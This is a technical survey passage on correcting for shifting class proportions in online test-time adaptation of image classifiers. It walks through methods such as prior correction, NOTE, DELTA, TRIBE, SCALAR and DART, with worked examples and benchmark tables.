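Suppose a model learned from equal numbers of deer and foxes, and its average prediction over a stream is 80% deer. If 80% of the animals really are deer, prior correction multiplies the model's probabilities by the new class shares and renormalizes, so an image with an output of 0.5 gets a corrected probability of 0.8 for deer. If the stream instead contains as many foxes as deer, and fog makes every animal look more like a deer, the model behaves as if it had learned a prior of 80% deer. To remove that bias, we divide by the same shares and renormalize, and the image gets a probability of 0.2 for deer.

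We can't tell from the average prediction which case we are in. In the bell-curve example, the equal-share model gives an average probability of 72% for "positive" on a stream with 90% positives. A model that wrongly assumes 90% positives gives an average of 74% on an evenly divided stream. These averages are close, but we must add 2.20 to the first model's log-odds and subtract 2.20 from the second's.

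In general, the right factor for class $y$ is $q(y)/m(y)$, where $q$ is the true prior of the stream and $m$ is the prior implicit in the model's outputs. Under pure label shift, $m$ is the training prior, which we may know. Once corruption or self-training has changed the outputs, $m$ is unknown too. (Work on image–text models such as CLIP divides by an estimated prior for a similar reason.)

The distinction between a skewed stream and a biased model matters less for weighting the update. Both produce too many pseudo-labels of one class, and giving that class less weight counters either one.

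### Distribution alignment

Dividing by the average prediction has a history in semi-supervised learning. In 1992 John Bridle, Anthony Heading and David MacKay proposed training a classifier so that its output depends as much as possible on its input. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, write this objective, the mutual information, as

$$I(y;x) = H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_x[p(y|x)]\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[H(p(y|x))\bigr].$$

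Maximising the second part is entropy minimisation. The first part is largest when the model uses all classes equally on average, so it penalises the collapse that entropy minimisation alone permits. But equal use is the wrong goal when the classes are not equally common.

Berthelot and colleagues therefore align the predictions with a chosen prior, in a step called distribution alignment. They keep a running average $\tilde p(y)$ of the predictions over the last 128 batches and change each pseudo-label to

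$$\tilde q(y|x) \propto p(y|x)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\tilde p(y)},$$

where $\pi$ is the class prior of the labelled examples. If the running average is 80% deer and half the labelled examples are deer, an output of 0.6 for deer becomes 0.6 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.375, against 0.4 × 0.5/0.2 = 1 for fox. After rescaling, the probability of deer is 0.27. If 80% of the labelled examples were deer, the output would stay at 0.6.

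Removing this step raised the error on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images from 5.94% to 7.28%, measured on a single choice of those images. The setting was favourable because the labelled and unlabelled images had the same class prior. A model that adapts to an unlabelled stream has no labelled examples from which to estimate $\pi$.

### Balancing the memory

Test-time methods first balanced other parts of the update. *NOTE* balances the images from which the model learns. It keeps a memory of 64 images, each with its predicted class, and Gong and colleagues fill it by these rules:

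1. While there is room, add every new image.
2. When the memory is full, find the class with the most images in it. If the new image belongs to another class, it replaces a random image of that largest class.
3. If the new image belongs to the largest class, it replaces an image of its own class with a probability equal to the number of such images in memory divided by the number seen so far.

If the memory holds 20 images of deer and the camera has recorded 200, a new deer image has a 10% chance of entering the memory. A herd that triggers the camera sixty times can therefore replace older images of deer but not images of foxes. After every 64 images, the model takes one entropy-minimisation step on the memory.

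*NOTE* also has a normalisation layer that uses the training statistics and corrects them only for images that deviate strongly. On correlated CIFAR-100-C, this layer alone reduced the error from 66.6% to 54.5%. Adding a memory with a random sample of past images reduced it to 48.2%, and balancing that memory reduced it to 47.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, random and balanced memories performed about equally well, with errors of 20.5% and 21.1%. Most of the memory's benefit thus came from spreading the sample over time. These streams contain every class equally often in the long run, so a random sample of the past is already nearly balanced.

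A lasting skew is a harder test. In *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation*, Su, Xu and Jia (2023) built CIFAR-10-C streams that combine runs of classes, a sequence of corruptions and a lasting imbalance. The table gives errors in percent for an even stream and for one in which the most common class is set to be about 200 times as frequent as the rarest. "Per class" is the average of the ten classes' error rates, which weights rare and common classes equally. TRIBE is the method they propose.

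| Method | Even stream | Skewed, per image | Skewed, per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 41.7 | 43.5 |
| TENT | 86.0 | 69.2 | 53.4 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 45.5 | 31.2 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 32.5 | 30.0 |
| TRIBE | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |

Class skew left *NOTE*'s error per class unchanged but made its error per image worse than the source model's, so *NOTE* must have misclassified the common classes more often than the rare ones. We would expect this from a balanced update with no correction for the class prior afterwards. When Su and colleagues changed which classes were common at each new corruption, the gap between the two error rates almost disappeared (29.7% per image, 30.3% per class). The bias apparently builds up while the same classes stay common.

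### Balancing the loss

*DELTA* (Zhao, Chen and Xia, 2023) keeps every image but changes its weight in the loss. It maintains a vector $z$ of class frequencies, which starts at equal shares and moves towards the average prediction of each batch. It gives an image with predicted class $k$ the weight $1/z_k$, then rescales the weights in the batch to average 1. If $z$ is 0.8 for deer and 0.2 for fox, then in a batch of three deer and one fox, each deer gets a weight of 0.57 and the fox gets 2.29.

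The vector $z$ reflects both the stream's skew and the model's bias. Zhao and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the weights then counter both. They also measured the bias on its own, using CIFAR-100-C images with Gaussian noise, where every class has 100 images. The source model predicted its most frequent class 956 more times than its least frequent. Replacing the training statistics with a moving average over test batches reduced this gap to 122. Adding TENT's entropy minimisation widened it to 270, though accuracy rose from 58.0% to 62.2%. Reweighting brought the gap back to 122 and raised accuracy to 63.9%.

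Zhao and colleagues compared reweighting with other remedies on ImageNet-C, using a version of entropy minimisation that emphasises images the model classifies confidently. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over classes. In the skewed streams, the rarest class has a tenth as many images as the most common class, or a twentieth if images of the same class also arrive in runs.

| Remedy | Even, random order | Even, in runs | Skewed, random order | Skewed, in runs |
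|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the loss | 49.9 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Dropping images of over-represented classes | 49.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 42.6 |
| Adjusting the logits by $z$ | 42.2 | 28.6 | 43.1 | 27.5 |
| Weak penalty for non-uniform predictions | 47.6 | 39.9 | 46.6 | 36.5 |
| Strong penalty for non-uniform predictions | 48.9 | 27.7 | 43.1 | 22.5 |

The strong penalty lowers accuracy only slightly on an even stream in random order, where its balanced target is correct, but halves accuracy on the hardest stream. Zhao and colleagues suspect that logit adjustment fails because it needs a better estimate of the class frequencies than $z$ provides. Reweighting can work with a rough estimate because it changes how much the model learns from a pseudo-label but not which class is assigned.

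Most of DELTA's gain on streams with runs comes from its normalisation, which uses the moving average. On the skewed ImageNet-C stream with runs, the normalisation raised TENT's accuracy from 22.5% to 39.6%, and reweighting added another 2.3 points. On a natural stream of YouTube video segments, TENT reached 51.7% alone and 75.7% with both parts of DELTA, which was less than two points above the unadapted source model's 74.0%.

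Reweighting can't repair wrong pseudo-labels. In the bell-curve example, most inputs labelled negative are really positive, and the weights amplify those mistakes. If the model can change only the constant $b$ in its log-odds, reweighted hard pseudo-labels move the threshold to about +0.7, where the error is about 35%. Unweighted training collapses with an error of only 10%, but the two recalls then average 50%, compared with 79% after reweighting. Balancing here preserves the rare class but greatly reduces overall accuracy. The reduction would be smaller for classes that overlap less.

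### Balancing the normalisation

TRIBE changes the statistics in the normalisation layers. It tracks a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ for each predicted class and gives all $K$ classes the same weight:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mu_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\left[\sigma_k^2 + (\mu-\mu_k)^2\right].$$

In the bell-curve example, subtracting the ordinary batch mean raised the error to 38%. Subtracting the average of the two true class means would do no harm, because that average is 0, but TRIBE has only pseudo-labels. The equal-share classifier's pseudo-labels give class means of 1.27 and −0.81. Their average is 0.23, and subtracting it gives an error of 21%. If we keep relabelling and recomputing, this average drifts to 0.66, the same value the nearest-centre rule reached, because both procedures use the midpoint between two pseudo-labelled groups. On ImageNet-C, where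 pseudo-labels are often wrong, Su and colleagues combine class-by-class updates, with equal weight, with updates that ignore the classes.

TRIBE trains a student on a teacher's confident pseudo-labels. It also needs a penalty that keeps the teacher's probabilities close to those of an "anchor", a copy of the source model with frozen weights and balanced normalisation. In a stream with a 100-fold imbalance, balanced normalisation alone reduced the error per image from 41.7% to 29.0%. Adding self-training without the anchor raised it to 36.6%, and the error per class rose from 26.4% to 65.9%. With the anchor, the error was 19.5% per image and 24.7% per class. Balanced normalisation alone evidently doesn't stop the common classes from dominating the predictions once the model trains on its own labels.

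### SCALAR: balancing a queue of predictions

The newest of these methods balances the pseudo-labels directly. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, add a module called SCALAR to existing self-training methods. SCALAR keeps a queue of the model's latest outputs, normally 1,024, and adjusts them together until the class shares in the queue approximately match a chosen target. The model then trains on the adjusted probabilities of the current batch. The older predictions are used only in the adjustment, so that a batch of eight images need not represent a thousand classes by itself.

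The adjustment uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which alternately rescales the columns and rows of a table. Take four images with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 for deer and the rest for fox. The deer column sums to 2.8 and the fox column to 1.2. A uniform target asks for 2 and 2. Each round has two steps:

1. Multiply each column by its target sum over its current sum. Deer probabilities shrink by a factor of 2/2.8 = 0.71 and fox probabilities grow by a factor of 2/1.2 = 1.67. The third image now has 0.5 for each class.
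2. Rescale each row so that its probabilities again sum to one. This disturbs the column sums slightly, so the next round repeats both steps.

| Image | Probability of deer | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Sum | 2.80 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

One round is distribution alignment, with the queue in place of the running average. Further rounds remove the remaining mismatch. The result has the form

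$$Q_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}\,c_j}{\sum_k P_{ik}\,c_k},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the original probability of class $j$ for image $i$ and $c_j$ is one multiplier per class. This is prior correction with multipliers that the algorithm chooses to meet the target. If three of the four animals really were deer, the uniform target would have made the third pseudo-label worse. A target of 70% deer would have left the table unchanged.

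Before balancing, SCALAR sharpens the predictions by dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.1, which turns a two-class probability of 0.6 into 0.98. The loss on the balanced targets makes up half of the training loss, and the host method's original loss makes up the other half. The final predictions come straight from the model, without balancing.

To follow collapse without labels, Amar and Lindenbaum compute the effective number of classes,

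$$C_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y)\Bigr),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction in the window before balancing. For the four images above, $\bar p$ is 0.7 and 0.3, and the effective number is 1.84. Equal use of 1,000 classes gives 1,000, and equal use of 50 gives 50. In their tests, error tended to rise as this number fell. A low value can also be correct, because the stream may really contain few classes.

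### No target, a uniform target and the true prior

The main experiment uses ImageNet-C and a vision transformer in a teacher–student set-up. Within each of the 15 corruptions, 50 classes have 100 images each and the other 950 have one each, so the 50 make up 84% of the images. These 50 classes change with each corruption. The true shares alone give an effective number of classes of about 124, compared with 1,000 for a uniform target. Amar and Lindenbaum control the speed of adaptation through the learning rate and how quickly the teacher follows the student. The table gives the error on the stream, followed after the slash by the error on clean images after adaptation. Both are percentages averaged over three runs.

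| Target | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 / 76.4 | 48.3 / 25.2 | 47.5 / 17.4 |
| Uniform | 48.1 / 21.1 | 42.9 / 18.2 | 49.1 / 17.3 |
| True prior of each corruption | 46.1 / 22.2 | 42.5 / 17.7 | 48.2 / 17.1 |

With fast adaptation, two of the three runs without a target collapsed, which Amar and Lindenbaum define as a final error on clean images above 95%. No run with a target collapsed, even when the target was uniform and therefore badly wrong for this stream. Using the true prior instead of the uniform target improved results on the stream by only another 2.0 points. Sharpening does not explain why the targets prevented collapse, because when Amar and Lindenbaum sharpened the pseudo-labels without balancing them, two of three runs still collapsed and the error was 90.7%.

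A wrong target can work this well partly because it mostly changes labels the model is unsure of. The dominant classes are roughly 17 times as common as they would be under equal shares. Dividing a class's odds by 17 lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.35, but lowers one of 0.999 only to 0.98. The unbalanced half of the loss also pulls the model back towards its own predictions.

With slow adaptation, no run collapsed, and the uniform target raised the error by 1.6 points. The true prior raised it by 0.7 points, so the uniform target's mismatch with the stream explains only about half of that increase. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.4 to 0.8 points. The best results in the table come from adapting at medium speed with a target. Balancing therefore also helps by allowing a speed at which the model learns more, although choosing that speed without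 labels remains a problem.

On the ordinary ImageNet-C stream, where the uniform target is correct, SCALAR reduced the error from 38.1% to 36.1%. The queue has to be long enough for this benefit. When it held 512 predictions for 1,000 classes, the error was 38.2%.

### Persistent skew and absent classes

In the main experiment, the dominant classes change with each corruption, so no class benefits from a bias for long. Amar and Lindenbaum also kept the same 50 classes dominant through five passes over all corruptions, about 446,000 images. In a stricter version, the other 950 classes never appeared. The host method was EATA, which minimises entropy only on images selected as reliable and not redundant.

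| Stream and speed | Target | Error, first pass | Error, fifth pass | Clean error afterwards | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent skew | None | 58.1 | 78.6 | 52.3 | 1 of 3 |
| | Uniform | 49.3 | 48.7 | 21.5 | 0 of 3 |
| | True prior | 47.9 | 43.3 | 21.4 | 0 of 3 |
| Absent classes, cautious | None | 51.2 | 44.2 | 18.3 | 0 of 2 |
| | Uniform | 51.6 | 48.7 | 17.6 | 0 of 2 |
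| | True prior | 51.8 | 42.6 | 17.4 | 0 of 2 |
| Absent classes, fast | None | 70.7 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 1 of 2 |
| | Uniform | 50.0 | 52.9 | 22.2 | 0 of 2 |
| | True prior | 54.6 | 37.3 | 20.6 | 0 of 2 |

Under persistent skew, the uniform target stopped the decline, unlike EATA's selection of images. But it also kept the model from improving much, whereas using the true prior reduced the error by 4.6 points over the five passes.

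The harm from a uniform target is clearest when classes are absent, because it assigns 95% of the pseudo-label mass to classes that never appear. With cautious adaptation, EATA without a target learned to specialise in the 50 classes that were present and finished 4.5 points ahead of EATA with the uniform target. With fast adaptation, the uniform target prevented the collapse, but the error still rose slowly. With the true prior, the error fell to 37.3%, the lowest in the table, although the true prior did worse than the uniform one in the first pass. Each figure averages only two runs.

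It is unclear how much of the gain from the true prior requires learning, because someone who knows that only 50 classes occur can rule out the other 950 in the final decision without training anything. Amar and Lindenbaum did not compare against this.

The protection against collapse matters most when the learning rate is far too high. In a further test, with skew of varying strength, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs at 60 times its stable learning rate, and adding the uniform target prevented all four collapses. At the stable rate, the target reduced the error only from 50.8% to 49.6%, less than the variation between runs. With TENT on the ordinary stream, the gain from the target was 1.0 point at the best learning rate and 20.9 points at 320 times that rate. Such rates are extreme, but nobody can tune the rate on the stream itself without labels, so a safeguard that adds 10 MB of memory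 and no measurable time may still be worthwhile. Amar and Lindenbaum have not yet tested SCALAR on naturally skewed streams.

An estimated prior may be a reasonable compromise between a uniform target and the true one, but the estimate can't be the adapting model's own average prediction. The column sums would then already match the target, so the Sinkhorn steps would change nothing, and a collapsing model would produce a collapsed target. An estimate from the frozen source model doesn't depend on the adapting model, but fog or noise can make it unreliable.

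## When the appearance of the classes changes too

All the estimators described so far assume that a classifier confuses the classes at the same rates as before deployment. Blur, fog or a new camera can change those rates, and predictions alone don't show whether the class mix or the error rates have changed.

The two-class classifier from the earlier example correctly labels 90% of A images and 80% of B images. Suppose the stream contains equal numbers of both, and blur lowers the recall of A to 60% without affecting B. The share of A predictions falls from 55% to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%. Inverting the old confusion matrix gives an estimate of (0.40 − 0.20)/0.70, or 29% A. A stream of sharp images with 29% A would also produce 40% A predictions, and the estimate would be correct for that stream.

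If the classes were equally common in training, prior correction multiplies the odds of A by 0.29/0.71, or about 0.4, on both streams. This is right for the sharp stream, but on the blurred stream, where the classifier already misses 40% of the A images, it moves even more images from A to B.

Write $C$ for the old confusion matrix, $C'$ for the matrix on the new images and $q$ for the true prior. In a large stream the prediction shares are $C'q$, so the estimate is $C^{-1}C'q$ and its error is

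$$\hat q - q = (C^{-1}C' - I)\,q.$$

Batch size does not appear in this formula, so more images make the estimate less variable but no more accurate. In the example, the estimated share of A is always four-sevenths of the true share. A small change in appearance causes a limited error. If neither recall changes by more than 5 percentage points, the share of images predicted as A changes by at most 5 points, and the estimate by at most 5/0.7, or about 7 points.

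### Richer outputs do not remove the ambiguity

Using predicted probabilities, or even the images themselves, may not help. Suppose the blur makes 43% of A images look exactly like B images and leaves the others unchanged. The recall of A is then 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.2, or 60%, as before. On the balanced stream, 29% of the images look like A and 71% look like B, just as on the sharp stream, so anything we compute from the inputs has the same distribution on both.

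*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) makes the general point that if two combinations of class prior and class appearance give the same input distribution, even unlimited unlabelled data cannot distinguish them. A penalty can select one of the two, but it adds no information about which is correct.

We can detect some changes in appearance from the share of the stream that the classifier labels A. Under label shift, this classifier labels between 20% and 90% of a large stream as A, so if it labels only 10% as A, the appearance must have changed. If the share is within that range, the appearance may or may not have changed.

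Resolving the ambiguity therefore takes a further assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly proves that, without such an assumption, no method that lacks labels from the stream can make prediction sets (lists of possible labels) both reliable and efficient for every class. Label shift and covariate shift are two assumptions that would be enough.

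Weaker assumptions exist. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) shows that unlabelled data determine the prior if the same function of the input rescales the density of every class, the class densities are linearly independent, and every class still occurs. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends expectation-maximisation to a similar setting, in which the joint distribution is multiplied by two factors, one depending only on the input and the other only on the class. Neither assumption fits the example, because the blur affects A but not B.

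### Generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, move the label shift assumption from the images to a representation $z = g(x)$, such as the features inside a network:

$$q(z|y) = p(z|y) \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

If a network turns sharp and blurred deer into the same features, the methods for label shift, including the inverted confusion matrix, work on those features. Zhou and colleagues rely on this assumption for ODS and its error bound.

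There is always some representation in which each class has the same distribution before and after the shift, so assuming that one exists restricts nothing. Mapping every image to zero is an example, but it makes classification impossible. The features of a particular useful network need to have this property, and this cannot be confirmed from unlabelled data.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues derive a necessary condition that the stream's features have the same distribution as the training features after we reweight the training classes by the true ratio of new to old prior. That ratio is unknown, and in the blur example the wrong estimate of 29% A makes the match perfect. Their sufficient condition also requires each class to stay in its own region of the feature space in both training and use. We would need labels to check that blurred A images have not moved into B's region. *A General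 Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes the same difficulty for learned features that contain everything relevant to the label. If the probability of a label given those features can change, unlabelled data no longer determine the joint distribution of labels and features.

Forcing the training and stream feature distributions to match without reweighting can cause large classification errors. Suppose the classes were equally common in training, 90% of the stream is positive, and the features have identical distributions in both. A classifier that makes no errors on the training data then labels half the stream positive, so at least 40% of its labels are wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this error. To avoid this error, they add estimated class weights to three existing alignment methods.

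### Learning the confusion pattern in advance

Another approach is to learn before deployment how an uneven batch distorts the classifier's outputs. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, do this for models that compute their normalisation statistics from each test batch. In the bell-curve example, an uneven batch shifted these statistics, which made the classifier assign images of the common class to the rare one. Jang and Chung found that, for a given class mix, real models make similar mistakes whatever the corruption, such as confusing cats with dogs or cars with trucks. Their method, DART, learns this pattern from clean training images and uses it to correct the model's predictions on corrupted ones.

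DART is a two-layer network that receives two summaries of each batch of images $B$: the average prediction and a measure of average confidence,

$$d = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y=1}^{K} \log p(y|x),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The average prediction alone is misleading. As the imbalance grows, it moves away from equal shares at first but then back towards them, because normalisation leaves the model unsure about a batch that contains almost only one class. The confidence measure keeps falling, so it separates a balanced batch from an extremely uneven one.

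DART uses these inputs to compute a $K \times K$ matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, then replaces the classifier's logits $z$ with $zW + b$. Prior correction only adds a constant to each logit, while the matrix can also transfer evidence between classes the model tends to confuse.

To train DART, Jang and Chung draw batches from the labelled training set with class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. They pass each batch through the frozen classifier and adjust DART until the corrected predictions fit the labels. On evenly mixed batches, a penalty keeps $W$ close to the identity matrix and $b$ close to zero, so that DART barely changes the predictions.

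The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The imbalance is the size of the most common class relative to the rarest.

| Method | Even stream | 10-fold imbalance | 100-fold imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.7 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| Batch statistics only | 85.2 | 79.0 | 67.0 |
| Batch statistics with DART | 85.2 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| TENT | 86.3 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| TENT with DART | 86.5 | 86.7 | 88.2 |
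| DELTA | 85.9 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| DELTA with DART | 85.8 | 85.9 | 87.6 |
| ODS | 85.9 | 83.8 | 76.5 |
| ODS with DART | 85.9 | 85.0 | 84.9 |

When used with batch statistics alone, DART restores accuracy almost exactly to its level on the even stream, so it mainly repairs damage done by the normalisation. On CIFAR-10.1, whose uncorrupted images need little adaptation, it did not repair all of the damage. At 100-fold imbalance, accuracy was 88.3% without adaptation, 64.6% with batch statistics and 85.6% with DART.

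DART could mistake a corruption for an uneven class mix, as the inverted confusion matrix did in the blur example. On the even stream, which tests this, DART did not reduce average accuracy over the 15 corruptions. At 100-fold imbalance, adding the matrix to the vector raised DART's accuracy from 80.7% to 85.1%, and the matrix alone gave 83.0%.

The method becomes much weaker with many classes, because its training covers only a small fraction of the possible class mixes. Jang and Chung built a variant, DART-split, that first checks whether a batch is severely uneven and corrects it only if so. They tested it on streams in which one class at a time dominates. When the dominant class made up about 83% of its stretch of CIFAR-100-C, accuracy was 41.4% without adaptation, 18.8% with batch statistics and 50.2% with DART-split. At the same level of dominance on ImageNet-C, the figures were 18.0%,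 8.4% and 11.5%, so not adapting was best. For ImageNet, Jang and Chung had to reduce the correction to one multiplier per class, so it can no longer transfer evidence between classes.

DART needs labelled training data before deployment but not afterwards. Training it for CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes on one GPU. When used with batch statistics alone, DART adds almost no computation at run time. When used with TENT, it doubles the computation for predictions because it also uses the outputs of a second, unadapted copy of the classifier. The measured time on CIFAR-10-C rose from 3.9 to 4.8 seconds.

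### An adapter that takes the estimated prior as input

DART starts from a model trained on equally common classes. In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) consider a model trained on imbalanced classes and tested on corrupted images with a different class imbalance. Their adapter is a small network that adjusts the classifier's last layer to suit the estimated class prior.

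The estimate is a moving average of the model's own predictions, starting from equal shares for every class. Park and colleagues then compress it into a single number. They give each class a coefficient based on its frequency rank in the training data, multiply each estimated share by its coefficient and add up the results. Training was more stable with this number than with the full list of shares. The adapter outputs a scale and shift for the final features, plus changes to the last layer's weights and biases.

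Park and colleagues train the adapter on the original labelled data while the model stays frozen. In each step they choose one of three priors as input: the training prior $\pi$, equal shares, or the training prior with the order of the classes reversed. The loss is the cross-entropy of

$$\text{softmax}(z + \tau\log\pi),$$

with $\tau$ equal to 0, 1 or 2 respectively. Since the loss already adds $\tau\log\pi$, the adapter learns logits from which that amount is missing. With $\tau = 0$ they suit the training prior, with $\tau = 1$ equal shares, and with $\tau = 2$ a prior in which the rare classes have become common. During use, the model minimises entropy on the adapter's corrected outputs.

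The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for models trained with a 100-fold class imbalance. The uneven test streams have a 50-fold imbalance, with the classes in the same order of frequency as in training or in reverse.

| Method | Same order | Even stream | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.8 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| TENT | 80.4 | 43.7 | 20.3 |
| TENT with adapter | 80.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 |
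| *NOTE*'s normalisation | 76.2 | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| *NOTE*'s normalisation with adapter | 80.6 | 63.3 | 71.6 |

The adapter helps most when the test prior is far from the training prior, but with TENT it still did worse than the source model on the reversed stream. It made a large gain on that stream only with *NOTE*'s normalisation, which depends less on the mix of classes in the batch.

These streams suit an adapter that receives only one number, because they all lie on a line from the training order to its reverse. With three classes and coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, a stream containing only the second class gives the same number, 2, as an even mix of the first and third, so the adapter makes the same changes for both. On DomainNet, a set of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches whose class proportions differ naturally, the average gain over TENT was 1.3 points. On two of the twelve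 pairs of training and test styles, the adapter did slightly more than a point worse than TENT.

Park and colleagues also gave the adapter the true prior. With *NOTE*'s normalisation, this raised average accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.2 on ImageNet-C. But on the even CIFAR-10-C stream, it raised accuracy from 63.3% to 69.6%, so errors in the estimate can still lower accuracy considerably. The adapter adds only about 1% to the parameters of a small network and 0.02% to its computation. Like DART, it requires labelled data and an extra training stage before deployment.

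Jang and Chung tested two design choices in DART's adapter. Changing the last layer's parameters instead of transforming the logits lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 82.3% at 100-fold imbalance. Training on only three class mixes raised accuracy to 87.3% on streams that resembled one of them, but lowered it significantly when the dominant class varied.

### Updating the features and estimating again

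DART and the adapter learn their corrections before deployment. In *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024) instead keep improving the features during deployment and rebuild the prior estimator to match. They use self-supervised learning, in which the training task supplies its own labels. For example, the network learns to predict how many degrees an image has been rotated.

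The method wraps around an existing tracker such as FLH-FTL:

1. In every round, estimate the prior and correct the predictions using the latest model.
2. Every 100 rounds, update the features on the unlabelled images collected since the last update.
3. Retrain the last layer on the stored training data, then recalibrate the model on held-out data.

The third step matters because prior correction starts from the probabilities that would be right under the training prior, and new features make those probabilities less accurate. The order of the steps also matters. If a round's images are used to update the features before they are used to estimate the prior, the model is no longer independent of those images, and the loss estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. With FLH-FTL, reversing the order raised the error from 7.5% to 8.3%.

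Under strict label shift, Wu, Datta and colleagues bound the average loss by the sum of the updated model's loss with the true prior, a tracking term of order $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, and a smaller term that shrinks as the stream gets longer. Better features lower the first term and better tracking the second. On clean CIFAR-10 images with class shares that followed a sine wave, feature updates reduced the error of FLH-FTL from 12.0% to 7.5% and increased the running time from about 1.2 to 4.2 minutes. Updating the features in every round would have taken 285 minutes and given an error of 11.2%, because updates on ten images are very noisy.

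Much of this gain depends on the stored training data. When the method updated the features but kept the old last layer, the error was 10.4%. Retraining the last layer on the full training set removed the other three points of error. A deployed model that cannot keep its training data would therefore get about a third of the gain.

On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, fog or pixelation, Wu, Datta and colleagues again found lower errors with feature updates, but their guarantee does not cover this case. They argue that self-supervised updates gradually align the features of clean and corrupted images until generalised label shift holds. However, matching the overall feature distributions does not guarantee that the distributions match within each class. Measuring the confusion matrix again on clean labelled images does not solve this problem, because it gives the new model's error rates on clean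 images, while the stream contains corrupted ones.

### A comparison across many shifts

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on 14 datasets of images, text and tables in *RLSbench*. They combined natural changes in appearance, such as a different hospital or a different style of picture, with class proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. This gave 560 pairs of training and test distributions, for which they trained more than 30,000 models. They chose the settings using only data from the training distribution, since labels from the test distribution would not be available in practice.

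When class proportions changed little, adaptation often helped. Under the most severe changes, every popular method except Noisy Student was less accurate on average than the unadapted model. Garg, Erickson and colleagues added two steps to each method. During training, they resampled the data to balance the classes, using true labels for the training set and pseudo-labels for the test set. After training, they corrected the predictions for an estimated class prior. Together the two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class proportions changed greatly, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

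Prior estimates thus remain useful even when label shift holds only approximately. For images and tables, adapted classifiers gave better estimates than the original classifier, presumably because adaptation had compensated for part of the change in appearance. For text, the original classifier's estimates were often slightly better. On images, correcting for the prior slightly hurt TENT and batch-statistics adaptation when the class proportions had barely changed, as we would expect if the new appearance caused errors in the estimate that were larger than the shift being corrected.

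The importance-weighted methods that Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed for this problem improved on their unweighted versions, but under severe shift they often did worse than the unadapted model. Simple methods with the two added steps did better, and under the most extreme changes TENT and batch-statistics adaptation with both steps often did best.

These results do not carry over directly to a stream, because the benchmark allows repeated passes over a fixed test set alongside the labelled training data. The choice of when to stop training also changed the results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables, as much as many of the differences between methods. Garg, Erickson and colleagues say it is still an open problem to describe mathematically how prior estimators behave when the label shift assumption fails. The error formula above does this for estimates made by inverting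 the confusion matrix, but it requires the new confusion matrix, which can't be measured without labels.

### Inputs from unseen classes

A stream may also contain classes that were absent from training. An estimator over the known classes counts these inputs as known classes, because its estimated shares must sum to one. Suppose 40% of a stream is A, 40% is B and 20% belongs to a new class, which the two-class classifier labels A 70% of the time. The classifier labels 58% of the whole stream as A, and inverting the confusion matrix gives an estimate of 54% A and 46% B. This estimate omits the new class and makes A look more common than B, although the two are equally common.

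Some papers, including *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026), use "label distribution shift" to mean the arrival of new classes. Methods for label shift in the usual sense do not solve that problem. Lin and colleagues filter out images whose features are far from every known class before they update the model.

Such filters are unreliable on corrupted images. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted corrupted images into known and unknown classes by prediction entropy. Even the best possible threshold sorted only 76% of images correctly on CIFAR-10-C and 67% on ImageNet-C. Methods that lower entropy for images sorted as known and raise it for those sorted as unknown therefore change the entropy of many predictions in the wrong direction.

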